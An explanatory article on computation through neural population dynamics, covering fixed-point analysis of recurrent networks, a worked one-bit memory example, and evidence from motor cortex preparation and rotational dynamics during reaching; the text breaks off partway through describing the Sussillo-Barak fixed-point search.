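# Computation through population dynamics and fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks

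## What does it mean for a network to compute through its dynamics?

Computation through population dynamics is an approach in neuroscience that explains what a group of neurons does by describing how their joint activity changes over time. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and neuroscientists usually summarise a neuron's activity as its firing rate, the number of spikes per unit of time. An older and still common approach is to find what a neuron's rate depends on, such as the angle of a line on a screen or the direction of an arm movement. In the dynamical approach, researchers consider the rates of all the neurons in the group together and look for the rule that determines how those rates change from one moment to the next. In *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) ask how a neural circuit and its inputs create the changes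 in activity that result in perception, memory and action.

Much of the detailed work uses artificial networks. In a recurrent neural network (RNN), units feed back on one another, so the network's present state depends on its past states and inputs. Researchers can train an RNN to perform a task and then inspect every connection in it, which they can't do with a brain. But they still have to work out how the trained network performs the task. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed doing this by looking for states where the network's activity stops changing or nearly does, and studying the almost linear motion around them. The mathematics is fairly simple, and an example with two variables can illustrate most of it.

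### States, trajectories and flow

The general equation is

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the population state, the list of all units' activities at one moment. With N units the list has N numbers, so it marks one point in an N-dimensional state space. If three neurons fire one, two and no spikes within a ten-millisecond window, the state in that window is the point (1, 2, 0). The input u comes from outside the circuit. The function f gives the direction and speed of the state's movement from its current point, and drawing f as an arrow at every point shows the flow field. The state starts at the initial condition and follows the arrows along a path called the trajectory.

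Vyas and colleagues illustrate these terms with a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, since a pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be moving in either direction. Releasing the pendulum from two different points produces two trajectories through the same flow field. A push with a finger is an input. It drives the pendulum off its trajectory, and once the finger is gone, the pendulum follows the same flow field from its new state. Inputs to a neural circuit can also act as brief pushes. A steady input instead changes the flow field for as long as it lasts, so the circuit may respond differently to other inputs during that time.

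For a brain, f is unknown. For an artificial network the experimenter can write it down, and a common choice is the rate network

dx/dt = −x + J h(x) + B u

Each entry of x is now the activation of one unit. The function h, often the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent, turns activations into firing rates. The matrix J contains the strengths of the connections between units, and B contains the strengths of the connections from the inputs to the units. The term −x makes each activation decay towards zero unless the other units or the input sustain it. The network's output is a weighted sum of the firing rates.

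A network computes through its dynamics when inputs set its state or reshape its flow field, and the flow carries the state to where the output weights convert it into the right answer. On this view, a memory is a region that the state does not leave by itself, and a choice between two options is a place where the flow divides.

### Fixed points and the motion around them

With hundreds of units nobody can look at the flow field directly. Fixed points give a foothold. A fixed point x* is a state that does not change under the dynamics for a given input, so that f(x*, u) = 0. Write δx for a small displacement from it. To a first approximation the displacement obeys

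d(δx)/dt = A δx

where A is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of f at x*. Its entry in row i and column j tells how much a small change in unit j alters the speed of unit i. In the rate network that entry is J_ij h′(x_j), with an extra −1 on the diagonal. One fixed set of connections therefore yields different linear systems in different parts of state space, since a unit on the flat part of its S-curve passes on hardly any change.

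Linear systems are easy to interpret. *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020), a tutorial for newcomers, explains an eigenvector as a direction along which the state moves in a straight line, and its eigenvalue λ as the rate of that movement. A displacement along the eigenvector changes as e^(λt), so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce rotation. The imaginary part sets how fast the state rotates, and the real part determines whether it spirals in or out.

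Pollock's simplest case, dx/dt = ax and dy/dt = −y, has eigenvalues a and −1, and the type of fixed point depends on a. If a is negative, every nearby state returns to the origin, which is then an attractor. If a is positive, the origin is a saddle point, which states approach along y and leave along x, whereas a repeller would drive states away in every direction. If a = 0, there is no motion along x, and the whole x-axis is a line attractor, made up of fixed points that states approach along y.

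Line attractors matter because they can hold a continuous quantity. Adding an input u to the x equation at a = 0 gives dx/dt = u, so x becomes the running total of the input. In a larger network, a second set of eigenvectors, the left eigenvectors, determines how much of an input is added to the total. Holding the total requires a to be finely tuned. At a = −0.01, the total loses about a tenth of its value over ten units of time. That may be good enough for a task that lasts ten units, so Sussillo and Barak also look for slow points, which are states that change so slowly that they act as fixed points on the time scale of the task.

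A network's activity can also follow a limit cycle, a closed loop in state space that neighbouring trajectories approach, which produces a steady rhythm instead of settling at a fixed point. A linear system can oscillate too, but the size of its oscillation depends on its starting state, whereas the dynamics themselves set the size of a limit cycle. Only nonlinear systems can have limit cycles.

Near a fixed point, the motion is qualitatively the same as in the linear approximation, provided that the point is hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. This result is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, and it does not apply to states far from the fixed point. Line attractors also violate the hyperbolicity condition. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites the theorem and acknowledges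 this theoretical gap, but reports that it has not caused major trouble in practice.

Many networks advance in discrete steps instead of continuously. Displacements then shrink in directions where the eigenvalue of the step rule's Jacobian has magnitude below 1, and grow where the magnitude is above 1.

### A system that stores one bit

Sussillo and Barak illustrate their search for fixed points on a system with two variables, which also makes a small memory:

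dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

At a fixed point, both right-hand sides are zero. The second equation then gives x₂ = x₁/2, and the first gives x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1. Three states satisfy both conditions: (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2).

The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (1/2, −1). At the origin these become (0, 1) and (1/2, −1), and the eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0, which gives about 0.37 and −1.37. One is positive and one negative, so the origin is a saddle. States leave it along the direction (1, 0.37) and approach it along (1, −1.37). At each of the other two points the rows are (−1, 0) and (1/2, −1), and both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors.

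The sign of x₁ can represent the stored bit. A state at (−1, −1/2) stays there without any input, and a small disturbance dies away within a few units of time. The states that flow into the saddle form a curve through it, which is the border between the two memories. Between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, every state on one side of this curve ends at the first attractor, and every state on the other side ends at the second.

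To flip the bit from −1 to +1, an input has to carry the state across that border, and it has to act on x₁. A push on x₂ alone fails because the factor 1 − x₁² is zero at x₁ = −1, so x₁ cannot move, and x₂ relaxes back to −1/2. A sudden push of x₁ from −1 to 0 also fails, because x₂ is still at −1/2 and drives x₁ back down. With x₂ at that value, the border lies near x₁ = 0.35, so a push to 0.5 crosses it, and the dynamics then carry the state to +1.

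Real inputs last for some time, and they move the fixed points while they last. We can model such an input as a constant u added to the first equation. With u = 0.1, the lower attractor shifts to about (−0.88, −0.44) and the saddle moves toward it, to about (−0.21, −0.10). The state follows the attractor and returns when the input ends, however long the input lasts. Near u = 0.19, the attractor and the saddle merge and vanish. Above this value, only the attractor for +1 is left, so the bit will flip if the input lasts long enough. At u = 1, one unit of time is too short, but two are enough. If the bit is already +1, the same pulse leaves it unchanged. x₁ rises above 1 for a while, then falls back.

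No linear system could do this, because its fixed points are either a single point or a continuous set such as a line, so it cannot have two separate attractors with a border between them. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) lists coexisting attractors and chaos among the phenomena that linear models of neural activity cannot capture. Linearization avoids this limitation because it uses a separate linear system at each fixed point, which the analyst then has to combine.

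Training can also produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits and found eight attractors, one for each combination of bits, with saddles between them. As they gradually increased the strength of an input pulse, the network's trajectory passed closer to a saddle, until it crossed to the other memory.

### Networks trained on tasks and networks fitted to recordings

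That network was trained only to perform a task. Neuroscientists also use RNNs in a second way, which supports different conclusions. Vyas and colleagues call the first use task-based modelling and the second data modelling. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of how the brain controls movement, calls them "goal-driven" and "data-driven".

In task-based modelling, the researcher specifies inputs and the outputs that should follow, and an algorithm adjusts the network's connections until it produces those outputs. The training uses no neural recordings, and researchers compare the network with the brain only afterwards. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, describe a case from 2018 in which animals had to produce a time interval whose length was set by a cue. Neurons in the medial frontal cortex stretched or compressed their activity to fit the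 interval. A network trained on the same task did the same. In the network, the cue set the fixed points where the trajectory began and ended, and the speed of travel between them. This mechanism is sufficient for the task. The resemblance in activity makes it worth asking whether the cortex uses the same mechanism, but does not settle the question.

Data modelling starts from the recordings, and training adjusts the connections until the network's units reproduce the measured activity moment by moment. For example, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, fitted networks to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached for targets. Such a model is more closely tied to the brain, but Jamkhandi and colleagues acknowledge that many different connection matrices may reproduce the same activity. They narrow the choice by requiring J to have low rank, that is, to be a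 sum of a few simple patterns of connection. They also tested the method on activity from an artificial network that held a direction in memory and whose fixed points they knew. The fitted model recovered the layout of those fixed points, with one in the centre and the others in an approximate ring. The same check isn't possible for the monkey recordings, because the correct answer isn't known.

Vyas and colleagues note that the general equation is a simplification that leaves out changes in the connections and any neurons that the electrodes miss. Both kinds of model inherit this simplification.

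### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how the internal parts of artificial networks, such as language models, produce their behaviour. It has another vocabulary for explaining networks, and its two basic terms are feature and circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activation space that corresponds to a concept. The feature's activation has to predict the concept's presence, and changing it has to change the related behaviour. In practice, a feature is usually a direction in that space. Single units make poor features because many respond to several unrelated concepts.

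The same survey defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph that contributes to some behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the routes by which information passes between them. In one well-known example, two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, together let a language model pick up patterns from its prompt.

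The one-bit memory can also be described in these terms. The direction x₁ is a feature because we can read the bit from its value and change the bit by pushing on it. The circuit is a loop in which x₁ drives x₂ and x₂ feeds back to x₁. Changing the 1/2 in the second equation to −1/2 keeps the loop's nodes and edges but destroys the memory, because the origin becomes the only attractor. A circuit diagram with connection strengths would include this change, but we would still have to work out the flow to see that the memory is gone.

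The two kinds of explanation also differ formally. Barez and colleagues define circuits on graphs without loops, so a recurrent network must first be unrolled into one copy of its units per time step. A fixed point is neither a node nor an edge in the unrolled graph. According to the survey, some interpretability researchers suspect that features may themselves emerge from the dynamics of circuits. Bayones and colleagues regard single-neuron and population descriptions of the brain as complementary. This leaves open whether an explanation by fixed points and flow competes with one by features and circuits, so that evidence for the first would count against the second, or whether each supplies something the other lacks.

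## Why did neuroscientists turn from single-neuron tuning to population dynamics?

Much of the case for population dynamics comes from the motor cortex, a part of the brain's surface that helps control voluntary movement. Researchers studying this area first looked for tuning, which is how one neuron's firing rate depends on a stimulus or movement variable. In the late 1960s, Edward Evarts recorded single neurons while monkeys made push and pull movements. The neurons' activity varied with the force the monkeys exerted, and it often rose for one direction of movement and fell for the other.

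Two opposite directions reveal little about how a neuron depends on direction in general. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements and cell discharge*, therefore trained four monkeys to move a handle from a central light to one of eight lights on a circle. Of the 323 neurons that were active in this task, 241 changed their rate in an orderly way with direction. For about three quarters of those, the rate D followed a cosine curve:

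D = b₀ + c₁ cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the direction of the movement and θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction, where its rate exceeds the average b₀ by c₁. The curve is broad enough that about 70% of that increase remains at 45 degrees from the preferred direction, so any one reach involves many neurons. Georgopoulos and colleagues suggested that neurons with overlapping curves generate a movement together, but they did not establish how.

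A cosine curve doesn't show which variable the neuron encodes, either. All the movements began at the same point and had the same length, so the direction to the target, the velocity of the hand and (roughly) the force that set it moving were all aligned. A neuron that depended linearly on any one of these would appear tuned to all of them. Later experiments used more varied movements, but researchers still disagreed. Vyas and colleagues describe one camp that favoured high-level variables such as hand velocity and another that thought the neurons drove the muscles more directly.

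Eberhard Fetz doubted the premise, shared by both camps, that single neurons recognizably code movement parameters. He made his case in *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* (1992) and in *Saving the baby* (1992), his reply to commentaries on that article. A neuron that encodes direction should keep its relation to direction when the required force changes, or when the arm moves in a different part of space. Few motor cortex neurons seemed to do so, and the number shrank as experimenters added conditions. Among neurons with a demonstrable link to particular muscles, some followed steady force closely, but others behaved quite differently. Fetz proposed turning to network models, where a researcher can trace a unit's connections and find out what it contributes. In such a model, a unit whose activity looks wrong for the movement may make sense because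 other units cancel the inappropriate part.

Electrodes that record many neurons at once gave researchers more data for studying populations. In *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), Saxena and Cunningham describe a trend towards treating the population as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions, which they see as a revival of a classic idea. The discovery that neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of task variables also led researchers to study populations. But the population doctrine doesn't by itself favour dynamics, because a population can also encode a variable, as Georgopoulos and colleagues had supposed. To argue for dynamics, researchers needed evidence that the population's state at one moment helps determine its state at the next, and they looked for it in the moments before a movement.

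### Preparation as an initial condition

In an instructed-delay task, a monkey sees where to reach but must wait for a go cue. During the wait, neurons in the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex change their firing rates, and the changes depend on the upcoming reach. Vyas and colleagues report that monkeys react faster when they have had more time to prepare, and that electrically stimulating the cortex during the delay slows their reactions. So this preparatory activity seems useful.

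An account that goes back to the 1970s treats preparatory activity as a subthreshold version of movement activity. A neuron that will fire strongly during a rightward reach fires modestly while the monkey prepares that reach, so its activity has less far to rise to reach the threshold for movement. Averages over many neurons fit this account, and so do recordings from the system that controls rapid eye movements. The rival account treats preparatory activity as an initial condition. It brings the population state to a suitable starting point, from which the dynamics produce the movement activity.

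If preparatory activity is a weak form of movement activity, as the subthreshold account holds, each neuron should prefer the same reaches in both periods, but if it is an initial condition, the preferences need not match. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, compared the two periods in three monkeys that made 27 to 108 kinds of reach. For each neuron, they correlated firing rates before the go cue with firing rates around the movement. The average correlations in the four data sets were 0.21, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.13. When they measured movement activity at single moments, the average correlation had fallen to nearly zero by the time the hand began to move. Population averages had seemed to support the subthreshold account because the correlation was weakly positive and averaging hides how much the neurons differ.

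A weak correlation could also mean that preparation and movement have little to do with each other. Churchland and colleagues used a simple oscillator to show why this doesn't follow. Take two units whose joint state rotates about the origin at angular speed ω, from a starting state (a, b):

x₁(t) = a cos ωt − b sin ωt

x₂(t) = a sin ωt + b cos ωt

A quarter turn takes the state from (a, b) to (−b, a). Unit 1's activity is now −b, which does not depend on its starting value, a. Someone who recorded only unit 1 would find no relation between its preparatory and later activity, even though the pair's starting state determines what both units do next.

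The example suggests a better test, which is whether a neuron's preparatory rate predicts how strongly certain patterns appear across the whole population during the movement. Churchland and colleagues described each reach by the strength of a few patterns in the movement activity of all the other neurons, and fitted the neuron's preparatory rate as a linear function of those strengths. They made similar fits with reach endpoints, speeds, hand trajectories and muscle activity, and scored every fit on reaches that they had left out. The population patterns gave the best predictions in all four data sets, and the result hardly changed when they used only activity from after the hand had started to move. They acknowledge that activity before and during the movement might instead encode some movement variable that nobody has thought to measure. For some individual neurons, one of the other descriptions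 also fitted better.

Evidence from people also conflicts with the subthreshold account, which predicts that the motor cortex becomes slightly more excitable during preparation. *Selective Suppression of Local Interneuron Circuits in Human Motor Cortex Contributes to Movement Preparation* recounts that many experiments with magnetic pulses through the skull found the motor cortex less excitable. These results don't rule out the account, because inhibition might be holding back a real build-up.

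Another worry was that preparatory activity might be an artefact of making animals wait. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex regardless of how movement is initiated* (Lara and colleagues, 2018) compared reaches after a cue with reaches that monkeys began when they liked and near-automatic reaches that had no delay. For a given reach direction, a similar preparatory state came before movement in all three cases. In the near-automatic reaches, it led the movement activity by only a few tens of milliseconds. The state therefore doesn't depend on an imposed delay, and the brain can set it up quickly. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) proposes that the brain does this through feedback control. In this theory, a loop between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that sends signals to the cortex, corrects the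 preparatory state according to the movement errors it would lead to.

The older vocabulary is still in use. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026), which criticises a different theory of movement, cites preparatory activity as evidence that the nervous system specifies movement parameters in advance. In the dynamical account, preparatory activity sets an initial condition, which can also be tuned to such parameters because different reaches need different starting points. The two accounts differ on whether the tuning explains the activity's purpose.

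### Preparing without moving

Preparatory activity can be strong without moving the arm. One possible explanation is a gate, a set of inhibitory neurons that blocks the output until the go cue. Kaufman and colleagues looked for such neurons in *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* and found no sign of them, though they note that their electrodes could have missed a rare or small type of cell. They suggest that the output may instead ignore some patterns of activity, which would make a gate unnecessary.

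Suppose two neurons drive one muscle, which responds to the sum of their firing rates. At rest, each fires at 10 spikes per second, so the sum is 20. During preparation for reach A, the first neuron rises to 15 and the second falls to 5. The sum is still 20, so the muscle stays at rest. The direction (1, −1), along which one rate rises as much as the other falls, is therefore called output-null, while (1, 1), along which both rates rise or fall together, is output-potent because it changes the sum.

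The dynamics can then turn the preparation into a movement. For reach A, the preparatory state differs from rest by (5, −5). If the go cue starts a rotation, a quarter turn changes this difference to (5, 5). Both neurons then fire at 15, the sum is 30, and the muscle contracts. For reach B, the preparatory rates are 5 and 15. The same rotation brings both neurons to 5, and the muscle relaxes. The first neuron prefers A throughout, but the second prefers B during preparation and A during movement. Averaged over the two neurons, preparatory and movement preferences are unrelated, much as in the recordings.

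A real arm has many muscles, but there are far more neurons, which leaves many output-null dimensions. Vyas and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Kaufman and colleagues that found preparatory activity mostly in output-null dimensions and movement activity in output-potent ones. Kaufman and colleagues had to estimate which dimensions were null and which were potent. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Lebedev (2017) objects that the account appears to contradict some earlier results.

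A brain-computer interface converts recorded activity directly into the movement of a cursor, so the experimenter chooses the output and knows exactly which activity moves the cursor (potent activity) and which has no effect on it (null activity). Hennig and colleagues used one in *Constraints on neural redundancy* and found that null activity was not free to vary independently, because its distribution was coupled to that of potent activity. Null dimensions exist wherever there are more neurons than outputs, but a brain may not be able to use all of them freely. Other motor systems may not need null dimensions to prepare a movement without making it. For rapid eye movements, there is good evidence of an actual gate in the brainstem, as *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* explains.

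### Rotations during reaching

The two-neuron example assumed a rotation. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues looked for one in the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. They analysed nine data sets, with 469 neurons recorded on single electrodes and 364 recordings from implanted arrays. Two monkeys made only straight reaches, and the other two also made curved reaches around barriers on a screen.

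Animals often generate rhythmic movements such as swimming and walking with rhythmic neural activity, and the researchers found rotations of the population state in a swimming leech and a walking monkey. Reaching isn't rhythmic, so there was less reason to expect rotations there. To look for them, they developed a method called jPCA:

1. Average each neuron's rate over many repetitions of the same reach, and scale the neurons to similar ranges. At every moment, subtract the neuron's average over all reaches, so that only differences between reaches remain.
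2. Take 200 milliseconds of activity, beginning just before the rapid change that precedes movement. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to reduce the population state to six dimensions.
3. Calculate how the six-dimensional state x changes between successive time points, and fit these changes with dx/dt = Mx. The matrix M must be skew-symmetric, so that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal.
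4. Find the eigenvalues of M, select the pair with the largest magnitude, and plot the data in the plane that their eigenvectors define.

The restriction on M makes the fitted motion purely rotational. In two dimensions, M has rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0), so dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁. The state always moves at right angles to its position vector, so it circles the origin at a constant distance. The eigenvalues of M are purely imaginary, ±iω.

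A method that fits rotations will find the most rotational plane in any data, so the important results are those that the fitting doesn't guarantee. In each data set, the state rotated in the same direction for all reaches, even those that went in opposite directions or curved in opposite ways. Its starting point on the circle depended on the preparatory state. The plane captured 28% of the variance on average, close to the 29% that the second and third principal components captured together. Two or three such planes captured 50–70%. The purely rotational M also fitted the data almost as well as the best unrestricted matrix.

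Churchland and colleagues ran the same analysis on data where they expected no rotations. They found none in shuffled recordings. Neither simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity nor those tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk produced consistent rotations. Recorded muscle activity, which also rises and falls several times during a reach, showed only weak rotations. A population produces a rotation only if it has two activity patterns that stay about a quarter of a cycle apart across reaches.

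They also compared fast and slow reaches in two monkeys. If neurons encode velocity, their activity should change faster when the arm moves faster. But the rotations had about the same speed for both, at 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and 12.2 and 13.5 in the other. Faster reaches had larger rotations. A similar speed and a larger size would both make sense if muscle commands were built from the rotations. The researchers could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle by adding two brief oscillations of fixed frequency, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. But they fitted the amplitudes and phases separately for each reach, so this shows only that muscle activity could be produced this way.

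### Could something simpler produce the rotations?

Lebedev and colleagues (2019) argued in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak activity in a consistent order. A little trigonometry shows why. Suppose neuron n follows a wave with its own delay φₙ, so that its rate varies as cos(ωt − φₙ). This equals

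cos φₙ cos ωt + sin φₙ sin ωt

The population's activity is therefore the sum of two fixed patterns across neurons, cos φₙ and sin φₙ, whose strengths vary as cos ωt and sin ωt. Plotting one strength against the other gives a circle. If reaches differ only in how strongly the sequence occurs, the state will rotate in the same direction for all of them. The derivation doesn't depend on connections between the neurons, so another brain area could be triggering them one after another.

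*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rotations in several data sets to waves of activity that pass through the population. As the formula shows, the same activity can be described as a wave or as a rotation. Activity described as a wave may still come from the neurons' own interactions, but describing it as a rotation doesn't establish that it does.

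A fixed sequence, however, is too simple to explain the recordings. In the formula, each neuron peaks at the same time in every reach, but Vyas and colleagues point out that real neurons often have several peaks, and that their timing differs between reaches. They also cite work by Michaels and colleagues in which the rotations produced by sequence models didn't resemble the recorded ones.

The rotations might still follow from simple statistical properties of the data. Activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated with one another, and similar reaches evoke similar responses. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham developed a method to test whether an apparent population structure is just a by-product of these properties. According to Vyas and colleagues, the test showed that the dynamical structure in the motor cortex is not just such a by-product.

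Complex single-neuron responses don't always produce rotations in the population. In *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex during reaching*, Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018) compared the motor cortex with the supplementary motor area, which sends signals to it. Neurons in both areas have complex responses, but only the motor cortex shows the rotations. Even there, they are weak or absent when monkeys grasp objects. The evidence supports the view that rotations are a real feature of motor cortex activity during reaching, but it doesn't establish what drives them.

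### A network trained to produce muscle activity

Rotations would be easier to explain if they were a natural way to control muscles. Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues tested this with RNNs in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution for the production of muscle activity* (2015). They trained networks to reproduce muscle activity they had recorded from two monkeys during 27 kinds of reach. Each network received constant inputs that identified the reach, and a hold signal that ended when the movement was due. It had to turn these simple inputs into muscle activity that rose and fell at the right times.

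For each monkey, the researchers trained one network with penalties that favoured simple solutions and one without. Both networks reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with errors of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other. But only the simple network resembled the motor cortex. For the first monkey, jPCA gave these results:

| | Recorded neurons | Simple network | Complicated network |
|---|---|---|---|
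| Fit of a purely rotational system (R²) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Rotation frequencies (Hz) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |

They also compared the activity patterns directly by finding the ten best-matching pairs of patterns between each model and the recordings, then averaging their correlations. The average was 0.74 for the simple network and between 0.49 and 0.59 for the alternatives, which included the complicated network, models of neurons tuned to movement variables, and an untrained network that received the same inputs.

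The untrained network is an important baseline because Sussillo and colleagues set the inputs from recorded preparatory activity, which built in some resemblance to the brain. The gap between 0.59 and 0.74 is therefore a better guide than 0.74 alone to what training and simplicity added.

Because they knew every connection, the researchers could also work out how the simple network operated. When the hold signal ended, the network had a single fixed point. The state moved towards it in much the same way for all reaches and then rotated around it, with an amplitude and phase that depended on the reach. Near the fixed point, activity decayed quickly along most directions of the linearized system. Along a few directions it lasted roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds, and along at least three of these it oscillated, at frequencies between about 0.5 and 2.5 Hz. The network was in effect a low-dimensional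 oscillator, and its preparatory state determined which muscle pattern it produced. The complicated networks, by contrast, had very many approximate fixed points.

This gives a reason, independent of jPCA, to expect rotations. They are a simple way to generate the required muscle activity, though not the only one. The networks had no arm and received no sensory feedback, so it doesn't follow that the motor cortex generates rotations on its own. The researchers report that the solution persisted in further simulations with reasonable forms of feedback.

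### Feedback and inputs from other areas

Kalidindi and colleagues (2021) gave feedback a much larger role in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*. They trained networks to control a model arm, with continuous sensory signals from the arm. The networks' activity rotated even after they removed the recurrent connections, so feedback through the arm was enough to produce the rotation. They also analysed recordings from two monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which receives information about touch and body position. A purely rotational system fitted this activity with an average R² of 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the arm's movements.

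That seems to conflict with the 2012 controls, in which simulated neurons tuned to movement variables showed no consistent rotations, but the outcome can depend on which variables the analysis includes. A swinging pendulum's position and velocity rotate in state space, and some descriptions of an arm's movement may contain similar pairs.

Churchland and colleagues note that the neural state starts to move about 150 milliseconds before the hand does, so feedback from the moving hand can't explain the start of the rotation. The similar rotation speeds in fast and slow reaches are also hard to explain if the neurons merely track the arm's movement. Neither argument rules out input from other brain areas, and in 2012, they allowed that the circuit might include the spinal cord and structures beneath the cortex. According to Vyas and colleagues, Sauerbrei and colleagues showed in 2020 that the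 motor cortex needs continuous input from the thalamus to generate its activity patterns during skilled movements.

In the equation dx/dt = f(x, u), the dispute is about how much of the change in activity comes from the population's present state, x, and how much from its input, u. If u can vary without limit, the equation can fit any recording and therefore explains nothing. A useful check is whether similar states are followed by different movements through state space, which Russo and colleagues called tangling in 2018. High tangling would mean that the present state doesn't determine what comes next. Their evidence suggests that much of the motor cortex's activity serves to keep tangling low. We would expect low tangling from internal dynamics, but a reliable loop through the thalamus could also produce it. *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models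 of motor control?* (2024) describes the role of inputs before and during movement as still being studied.

In *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies for generating muscle activity* (2022), Saxena, Russo and colleagues had monkeys turn a pedal at different speeds and trained networks to produce the same muscle activity. The trajectories of population activity in the motor cortex were organised like those in the networks, and less like those of the muscles.

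### Inputs that set the speed of a trajectory

In an older model of timing, activity ramps up until it reaches a threshold and triggers the movement. In the dynamical model, population activity follows a similar path each time, and an input sets its speed to suit the interval. If the input multiplies the flow field F(x) by a number s, so that dx/dt = s F(x), the path stays the same and the travel time is divided by s. An interval one and a half times as long therefore requires two thirds of the speed.

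In a study by Wang and colleagues (2018), the medial frontal neurons that stretched or compressed their activity to fit an interval behaved in this way. Vyas and colleagues note that neurons in the thalamus sent the cortex a roughly constant input during each interval, at a level that varied with the interval's length. The input could therefore be setting the speed of the cortical activity, although this correlation doesn't prove that it does.

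Remington and colleagues (2018) separated the effects of a starting state from those of a lasting input. *Computation through Cortical Dynamics* (Driscoll, Golub and Sussillo, 2018) explains the experiment. Two signals, "Ready" and "Set", mark out an interval, and the animal must then respond after a delay equal to that interval times a gain of 1 or 1.5, depending on a cue. After an 800-millisecond interval, it should wait 800 or 1,200 milliseconds. The experiment used seven intervals. In the ten dimensions with the most variance, the trajectories of population activity were roughly parallel. The interval shifted them along one direction and the gain along another. For a given gain, the population's state at "Set" governed the speed of the activity that followed.

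The gain cue could have worked in the same way, by changing only the starting state, or it could have acted as an input throughout the trial. Networks trained with a constant gain signal matched the recorded trajectories better than those trained with a brief one. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that such an input shifts each neuron to a different part of its response curve. As in the rate network, this changes how strongly the neuron passes on small changes in activity, and therefore the flow. The same neurons could then perform related tasks without new connections. Driscoll and colleagues also warn that a network's inputs, its initial connections and the penalties used in training can greatly affect the solution it learns.

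## How are the fixed points of a trained network found and read?

We could find the fixed points of the one-bit memory by hand because it has only two equations. A trained network may have a thousand, each containing S-shaped functions of many units' activations, so we can't solve them by hand. Running the network until it comes to rest finds attractors, because nearby states move towards them. Running the equations backwards in time finds repellers in the same way. Neither method finds saddles, which matter because they are where the flow divides between one outcome and another.

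Simulating a network does not normally find its saddles. In the one-bit memory, the saddle at the origin has eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. A state that starts a millionth of a unit to one side of the border between the two memories first approaches the saddle, but its displacement along the outgoing direction grows as e^(0.37t). After about 31 units of time this displacement reaches 0.1, and the state then leaves for one of the attractors. Only a state exactly on the border would reach the saddle, and a computer's rounding errors would soon push it off. Running the simulation backward does not help, because reversing time flips the sign of both eigenvalues and still leaves one outgoing direction. In a network of 1,000 units, a saddle with one unstable direction would have 999 in reversed time.

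Running a network forwards is still useful when only its attractors are of interest. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, studied the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that takes 50 internal steps to classify an image. Hannagan froze the network's memory at a given step and repeatedly applied the same update. The state converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, always to an attracting fixed point. Another 3,456 runs from other starting states ended at the same fixed points as the original runs, which is good evidence against a second attractor. But these runs could not have ended at a saddle, so they don't show whether the network has any.

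### Searching for states of low speed

Sussillo and Barak instead search for states where the speed is low, whatever the flow does around them. Write F(x) for the flow field at a fixed input. They define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

The length |F(x)| is the speed of the state at x, so q has the form of the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 1. Since q is never negative and equals zero only at fixed points, an optimization algorithm can search for them by starting from some state and repeatedly changing it to lower q. The search doesn't simulate the network, so its path through state space need not match one the network would follow, and the network's connections stay unchanged.

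Saddles pose no special difficulty for this search. At a small displacement δx from a fixed point, F is approximately A δx, where A is the Jacobian, so

q ≈ ½ δxᵀ AᵀA δx

where ᵀ marks the transpose. The eigenvalues of AᵀA are never negative, whatever the signs of A's own eigenvalues. At the saddle of the one-bit memory they are about 2.13 and 0.12, so q rises in every direction from the saddle, like the sides of a bowl.

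To go downhill, the algorithm needs the gradient of q:

∂q/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ) Fₖ, or ∇q = AᵀF

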